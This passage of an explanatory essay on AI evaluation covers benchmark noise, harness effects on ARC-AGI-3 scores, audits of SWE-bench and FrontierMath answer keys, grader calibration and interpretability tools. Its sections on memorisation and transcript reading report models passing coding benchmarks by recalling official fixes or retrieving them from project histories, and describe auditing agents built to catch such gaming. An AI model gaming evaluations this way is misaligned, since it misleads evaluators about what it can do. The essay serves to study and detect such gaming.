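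The problem persisted after the fix. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford CRFM, the group behind HELM, cites outside researchers who measured an MMLU score of 65.22% where Google's Gemini paper had reported 71.8%, both with five solved examples in the prompt. It criticizes developers for often leaving out the prompt details needed to find the cause.

### What a test of agents adds

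In an agent test, the model takes a long series of actions instead of giving a single reply. One of Inspect's examples is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, on a computer. The harness starts a sandbox, copies the challenge files into it, and gives the agent tools for running shell commands and Python programs. When the agent submits an answer, the grader checks whether it contains the flag.

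The example allows three submissions and 30 messages, and both limits affect what the score means. A pass means the agent succeeded within three submissions. An agent that would have found the flag at message 34 scores zero, the same as one that never understood the task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, another page of Inspect's documentation, the harness still grades an attempt that hits a limit and nearly always marks it incorrect.

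Testers can limit the messages, tokens, money or time an agent uses. Inspect distinguishes elapsed time from working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy server. If testers limited only elapsed time, an agent could score lower just because the model provider's servers were busy.

Token limits that once did little harm can become too tight as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the company Irregular, found that recent models make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens on cybersecurity tasks than typical settings allow, and solve some tasks that no model had solved before. A score obtained under a low token limit is a lower bound on what such a model can do.

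### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points because the model was run with different scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions (unrelated to the school science test), and its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It calls both set-ups harnesses, although they differ in the scaffold.

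Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

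OpenAI had already argued that the generic set-up distorts the result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains and sells its models with this kind of memory, so in its view the low score came from removing it.

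The other reading is that each figure fairly measures a different system. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for everyone, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to the model and its software together. The technology news site also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's score.

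ARC Prize's full results support OpenAI's explanation of what held the model back. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", while its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. The Standard scores are therefore poor evidence that Astra can't work out the games. Other developers can call the features that the adapter uses, so 99.9% is the more useful number for someone deciding what to build with Astra.

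Astra's score with tailored software is the wrong one for ranking it against models that ran on the Standard harness. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia, so Astra isn't alone in benefiting from such software. A common interface removes that advantage, though it may still suit one developer's training better than another's. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems the right solution.

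### Measuring small changes during training

Developers also test models during training. They save copies called checkpoints and run the same tests on each to find out whether a change to the data or the design helped. The non-profit AI laboratory Ai2 released *olmo-eval*, a harness for this work, in June 2026. In it, a task defines the questions and scoring, a suite groups tasks that developers run together, and a separate harness setting controls how the model runs. A developer can test a checkpoint on its own, then add a search tool with one command-line option.

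This swap keeps the questions and the scoring the same, and Ai2 claims that it doesn't change what the task measures. But looking up an answer and remembering it are different abilities, and the Astra results show how much such a change can affect a score.

Open Evals reports that models learn to handle lettered options only after extensive training, so a test with letters could miss real progress in small early experiments. For these experiments, it recommends leaving the options out of the prompt and comparing the likelihood the model assigns to each answer.

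Most changes between checkpoints are small, so olmo-eval reports each score with a standard error and the smallest difference the test can reliably distinguish from noise. It also compares two checkpoints question by question.

### How much of a score is noise

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{500}}\approx 0.020$$

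for a score of 70% on 500 questions, or about two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that in each direction, so it runs from 66% to 74%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, interprets this by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The interval covers the luck of that draw as well as the randomness in the answers.

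The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. Suppose the 500 questions are about 100 passages, with five questions on each. If a model always gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the test has only 100 independent observations and the standard error is 4.6 points. Real tests fall between this case and fully independent questions. Miller calculates clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

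Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers ran nine models on 71 tasks, ten times each, so each model has 710 results but only 71 different tasks. Repetition is still useful because it averages out the randomness in the answers. Miller shows that if the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. In this case, no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

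Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness, even though it may take less compute than other methods. On a true-or-false test, a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time would then answer it correctly every time. In one of his examples, this raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, although the model itself is unchanged.

Comparing two models on the same questions calls for a different calculation, based on the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose model A gets 350 of 500 right and model B gets 335, a lead of three points. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. If A alone is right on 30 questions, B alone is right on 15, and the models match on the rest, the standard error of the average question-by-question difference is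 only 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The paired standard error is smaller because both models tend to miss the same questions, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies paired and clustered methods to the output of lm-eval and HELM. According to *evalci*, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. One simple negative control is therefore to compare two samples from the same model and check that the analysis finds no difference, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its null test.

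All these calculations treat the rest of the harness as fixed. When a language model does the grading, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also affect the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that once he counted this variation, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows while the score still depends on one grader.

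## Checking the tasks, the answer keys and the graders

Adding questions doesn't fix a wrong answer key either. If the key is wrong for one question in ten, a model that gets everything right will score about 90%, whether the test has a hundred questions or ten thousand. Someone has to check the questions for errors. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for three well-known benchmarks. OpenAI disowned two of them, and Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems in the third.

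### How an audit works

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a sound test of agents. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent has completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how to report results.

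An auditor starts by choosing items, which may be all of them, a random sample, or the ones that look suspicious. Experts or strong models then solve each item again, ideally before they see the official answer. The auditor compares their work with the key and with what the grader accepts. Most faults are of four types:

- The key is wrong, so correct answers fail.
- The task is ambiguous, and the grader accepts only one of several reasonable readings.
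- The grader rejects correct work, for instance because it expects a particular format.
- The grader accepts bad or even empty work. Suppose a customer-service agent is supposed to refuse a refund, and the grader checks only that the booking hasn't changed. A program that does nothing will pass.

Running a do-nothing program through the whole test is a cheap negative control for the last type.

The auditor then corrects or drops the faulty items. After correcting an answer key, testers can rescore the answers they already have, but after rewording a task they need to run the models again. Dropping items is simpler, but it may make the test easier, since task writers probably make more mistakes on hard problems.

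### Two audits of programming benchmarks

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 2023. Each task comes from a bug report or request that the developers of a public software project have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the developers' fix, and writes its own fix. The harness runs tests that the model never sees. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

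OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that those reviews missed many faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark. It examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

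In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that addressed three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

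The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, few of them can have impossible tests, but some may have tests that are too lenient, a fault that auditors won't find if they start from failures.

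The audit also led OpenAI to discover that models had memorized parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, over 15 turns per task, to find out what they had memorized. A language model judged how much each reply revealed. In the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

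OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later. By July 2026, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the benchmark. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, software agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

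The engineers judged each task before they saw the filter's analysis, which makes their count more convincing. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole benchmark and estimates that 15% to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable. The writer raised the problem with the maintainers and got no reply.

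The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is odd for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The model passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count at most 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought that lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which could explain about 69 of those passes. In the remaining 36 or more, the model probably guessed what the hidden tests wanted or found out some other way.

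### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished maths problems that can take specialists hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) put the rate of known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the total rate.

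The following May, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350.

The early estimate came from a random subsample, so it didn't have the selection problem of the SWE-bench Verified audit, but it was still about eight times too low. Most likely the reviewers missed errors. Checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it, and few reviewers will spend days on one problem. By 2026, models had become good enough to help. If strong models keep reaching the same answer and it differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the problem again.

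The errors had also affected a conclusion about the models, because many of the problems that seemed too hard for them probably just had the wrong answer in the key. In October 2025, Epoch pooled all its runs of various models and found that the models had solved 57% of the 290 private problems in the main part of the benchmark at least once. It guessed that rerunning them would never get the total past 70%, and that about 20% of the problems were sound but too hard for them. But the second version corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in that part, so only about 57% had been sound. The two figures match partly by luck, because models can sometimes get a flawed problem right.

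Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected problems, while their ranking stayed similar. Comparisons between models based on the old version were therefore mostly sound, but the old scores understated how much research-level maths AI could do.

### Who does the checking

OpenAI sells programming models, so it benefits from finding that benchmarks unfairly mark them down. To its credit, it also published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised answers, and it publicly withdrew its advice about SWE-bench Pro. The choice of which items to review is a bigger worry than dishonesty. A company that investigates its models' failures but not their successes will mostly find faults that lowered its scores, even if every reviewer is scrupulous.

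Epoch's position is also awkward, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this arrangement. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of the later announcement of o3. The corrections raised every developer's scores, so they don't look like a favour to OpenAI. But other developers can't check the corrections, because all but twelve of the problems are secret. Publishing Epoch's verdict on each problem would let outsiders dispute it, but would also leak the problems.

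Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks and found misaligned incentives and gaming among the recurring complaints. They want benchmarks to face as much scrutiny as the models. At present, much of that scrutiny depends on whoever runs a benchmark. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found and fixed faults in the software it used to run the benchmark, then confirmed its set-up by reproducing a score that OpenAI had published. Reproducing the score was a sensible check on the software, but it couldn't reveal the broken tasks because both organisations were using the same ones.

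### Checking a grader against people

Suppose researchers check a language model's grading against human labels, as Ren and colleagues did for MASK, and people label 140 answers:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 18 | 24 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 96 |

The grader agrees with the people on 114 answers, or 81%. That may sound good, but a program that failed every answer would agree on 120 of them, or 86%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

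$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.814-0.643}{1-0.643}\approx 0.48$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement expected if the people and the grader each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. The people pass 14.3% of answers and the grader passes 30%, so by chance they would both pass 4.3% and both fail 60%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that fails every answer gets a kappa of 0.

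Kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. This one is much too lenient. It passes 18 of the 20 correct answers, a true positive rate of 90%, but also 24 of the 120 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Anyone using its scores needs these two rates more than kappa.

Researchers can also create cases with known answers. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave ChatGPT a correct set of results from a chemistry experiment and other versions with a deliberate error. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, ChatGPT caught three of the five errors. It caught the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. The pilot is far too small to estimate error rates, with only six conversations and one person judging them, but its design is useful. The correct version is a negative control, and ChatGPT raised some speculative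 doubts about it. In one case, ChatGPT spotted a wrong unit but got the corrected calculation wrong, so finding a fault and repairing it need separate scores.

### Correcting the grader's count

Correcting this grader's total means allowing for both kinds of error. If *θ* is the true pass rate, the grader's observed pass rate *p* consists of correct answers that it passes and wrong answers that it also passes:

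$$p=\text{TPR}\cdot\theta+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}=\frac{0.30-0.20}{0.90-0.20}\approx 0.14$$

for a grader with the rates above that passes 30% of a model's answers. The true pass rate is less than half of the reported one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's work from 1978. The formula corrects only the total and can't identify which passes were mistakes.

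The error rates are estimates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the correction with a confidence interval. In the example, the false positive rate comes from 120 wrong answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 13% to 27%. With that uncertainty alone, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. A one-point error in the false positive rate matters six times as much here as one in the true positive rate, because there are six wrong answers for every correct one. It therefore makes sense to label more wrong answers, and the paper proposes a method for dividing the labels between correct and wrong answers to shorten the interval.

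*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes useless if the grader can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. With a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%, a one-point change in the observed pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists a true positive rate above the false positive rate as a requirement. The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader in the example passed only 15% of a model's answers, the corrected rate would be −7%, a clear sign that the error rates don't fit this set of answers.

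A bad fit often won't be so obvious. Suppose researchers measure the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for a newer model. The newer model is right just as often, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader passes 30% of them instead of 20%. The observed pass rate rises to 39%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 27%. The newer model seems almost twice as good, although it hasn't improved. The same thing can happen if a company updates the grader model.

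Having people label some of the newer model's own answers avoids this problem. One method, PPI++, starts from the pass rate people found in that sample. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the sample. This formula doesn't divide by the gap between the two error rates, so it stays usable with a poor grader, though a poor grader adds little to the human labels.

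The sample should be random. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, explain that a properly designed sample supports valid conclusions even if the AI's labels are arbitrarily biased, because researchers learn the errors from the sample and don't have to assume anything about them. Without a random sample, they have to assume that the AI errs in similar ways in different settings. (All of these methods also treat the human labels as the truth, which the history of FrontierMath's answer key suggests is optimistic.)

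### Reading the transcripts

A grader usually checks only the result of an agent's work. The transcript, which records every step, shows how the agent got there. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

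Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, measured how common this was. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), Cursor built an agent to read the transcripts and found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

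People read the score as the ability to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a fix retrieved from the history is very little evidence of that ability. This is true whether or not looking through the history is morally cheating, and a human programmer would probably do it too.

It's also hard to repair such a score afterwards. If Cursor had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, the model would have scored 32%, whereas leaving those runs out would have given 71%, close to the 73% it got once the shortcut was gone. So the model could have solved most of those tasks without the shortcut, and counting them all as failures would have badly understated its ability. Leaving them out worked well here, but it wouldn't if models took shortcuts mainly on tasks they couldn't otherwise solve. It's safer to close the shortcut and run the test again, although restricting the internet also cuts the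 model off from ordinary documentation, which may account for part of the drop.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a setup designed to prevent the problem from the start. Its agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Pilot runs exposed several shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. The agents now have no access to the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with standard code, and an auditing agent reads every transcript for signs of gaming. The researchers checked the auditing agent against human judgment. They also reviewed their own work against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and named the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

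Evaluators can also use transcripts and logs to find failures that aren't the model's fault and that the score alone wouldn't show. In its October 2025 work on FrontierMath, Epoch AI noticed that GPT-5 had run out of tokens on 3% of the problems. With ten times as many tokens, its score rose from 25% to 29%, though at least one of those four points must have had another cause, such as chance. Epoch also found that a software bug had set the model's reasoning effort to medium instead of high, as the researchers had intended. At high effort, the model scored 27% with the usual token limit.

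Testers should read a random sample of passes as well as failures. If they read only failures, they will fix the faults that lower scores but miss the exploits that raise them. An agent can do most of the reading, but it is then another grader with its own error rates. If exploits are rare, most of its flags may be false alarms, so a person still has to check each flag before anyone changes a score.

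## How interpretability tools turn activations into readings

A transcript records only what an agent wrote and did. To find out what the model computed along the way, researchers need its activations. Most interpretability tools read the residual stream, a list of usually thousands of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so every tool relies on some assumption about how the model stores information.

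### Probes

A probe assumes that a property, such as whether a statement is a lie, corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted sum of the numbers. Logistic regression, the method behind the lie probe described earlier, picks the weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this probability fit the labelled examples best, where *h* is an example's activation:

$$P(\text{property}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

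The difference of means is simpler. Researchers average the activations separately for examples with the property and examples without it, subtract the second average from the first to get the direction, and put the threshold at the midpoint:

$$w=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \text{threshold}=w\cdot\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for examples with the property and (0, 1) for the rest. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). The midpoint between them, (1, 1), scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so the threshold is 2. A new activation of (1.5, 3) scores 3, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the property as present. If both groups were equally common and normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, logistic regression would find the same direction given enough data, and a score of 3 would correspond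 to a 73% probability that the property is present.

The second number has a weight of zero, so the value 3 doesn't affect the probe's score, even though it is well away from both averages. The new activation may be unlike nearly everything in the training data, but the score doesn't reflect this.

Logistic regression can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, but the difference of means does not adjust for this variation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single number accounted for 59% of the variance in one model's activations. When one number dominates like this, directions for different properties look almost the same, so he recommends first dividing each number by its usual spread.

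### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only build a probe for a property they have thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It relies on the idea that a model can represent far more concepts than there are numbers in each activation, provided each concept has its own direction and only a few are active at once. An activation would then be the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which a small network could learn.

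McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a list of strengths *f*, with one strength for each dictionary entry, and a decoder adds up the entries in those proportions to rebuild the activation:

$$f=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f+b_{dec}$$

The columns of *W_dec* are the dictionary entries, which researchers call features or latents. There are many more of them than there are numbers in *x*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of entries in use:

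$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

A larger *λ* gives shorter, more readable lists and a worse reconstruction.

The function *σ* determines which entries stay active. Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 for four entries. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest, so with *K* = 2 it keeps 3.0 and 1.2 and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU keeps each entry that exceeds its own learned threshold, so if all four thresholds were 1.5, it would keep only 3.0. JumpReLU can therefore use more entries for a complicated activation than for a simple one, but the people training it can't directly set the number of active entries.

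Researchers disagree about whether JumpReLU or TopK works better. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU because they consider it slightly better than the alternatives. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) compared the two in a related tool and found that JumpReLU left 41% of the dictionary unused, against about 3% for TopK. JumpReLU also reconstructed the model's computations less accurately, even though it used more entries per token. However, Zhuo and colleagues were proposing their own TopK method, and they found JumpReLU sensitive to the size of the penalty, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

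The entries in a trained dictionary have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. McDougall and colleagues automate this. They show a language model passages that activate an entry and passages that don't, and ask it for an explanation, such as "mentions of legal deadlines". A model then gets the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the entry. A high score means the explanation predicts when the entry is active, but it doesn't show that the model under study uses the entry to handle legal deadlines.

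The dictionary as a whole is also hard to grade, and McDougall and colleagues say the field has no agreed measure of its quality. One common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the reconstructions.

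### Changing an activation

Probes and dictionaries can show that information is present in an activation, but the model may not be using it. A model reading a letter might encode the writer's likely age without this affecting its reply. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes.

In ablation, they remove something. With a direction *d* of length 1, the new activation is

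$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

In the two-number example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns (1.5, 3) into (0, 3). Some researchers use an average value instead of zero, because a zero may be unusual enough to disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers might run the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and score how much the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The score might be +4 for the first prompt and −4 for the second. The researchers save one layer's activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower", then run the Colosseum prompt and replace that layer's activation at the end of "Colosseum" with the saved one. If the score rises from −4 to +2, the patch carried over 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the difference.

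Patching supports a causal claim because the researchers changed only one activation and kept the prompt and the model's weights the same, so the patch must have caused the change in the output. Even a highly accurate probe can't support such a claim, because it may detect something that only correlates with what the model uses.

Patching still supports only a fairly narrow causal claim. A patch at one layer copies everything in the activation there, including any information about the Eiffel Tower's height. Researchers can copy less by patching only a chosen direction. If the model's measured preference for "Paris" is already at its maximum, a patch that adds to it will seem to do nothing. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against using a layer where the model has already made a decision to infer what that decision depends on.

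### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one place at a time, while an attribution graph maps the steps that lead to one output on one prompt. The main obstacle to building one is the MLPs, because each mixes the contributions of many neurons in a nonlinear way. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can represent a computation that the model spreads over several layers.

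Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of an 18-layer model with those of its replacements, excluding prompts where the original was very confident. The best replacement predicted the same token as the original on only 50% of the remaining prompts.

They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their values from the original run, and at each layer and token they add an error term equal to what the transcoder missed. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence that the features are right, because a poor transcoder with large error terms would match just as well. The error terms are also specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges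 with Scale* (2026) points out.

With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose two features have activations of 2 and 4, and their weights to the target are 1.5 and −0.5. Each contributes its activation times its weight, so they contribute 3 and −2. If an error term adds 0.5, the target receives 1.5 in total, and it becomes active if that total is above its threshold.

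In one example, a model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and produced "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features for saying that word's first letter to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because they fixed the attention patterns.

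Software prunes the graph before anyone reads it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

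Whatever a transcoder misses appears in a graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret, and these errors are still large. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues published a cross-layer transcoder they had trained for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. It leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained on average, and at least 38% in the hardest middle layers.

### The J-lens and the J-space

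Some newer tools give their readings in words, building on an older method called the logit lens. A language model multiplies the residual stream at its last layer by a fixed matrix *W_U* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at earlier layers to see which tokens already score highest. It works poorly in the early layers because a model doesn't store information the same way at every layer.

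Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculate how a small change to the activation at one token would change the final layer at that token and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

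The method produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects peculiar to one context. The method assumes that a linear approximation is good enough, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in one token. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model was writing neither word.

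The J-space is the set of activations that researchers can build from a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model depends on the J-space to report what it is processing. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered, the J-lens listed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

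A successful swap shows that these directions affect the answer, but other directions might affect it just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. They scaled the two parts to equal strength and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. That 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

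Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some of this effect is built in, because they defined the J-lens by its influence on the model's words. It's more surprising that a model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can consciously access, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two proponents of that theory, report in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

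### Answers and descriptions in sentences

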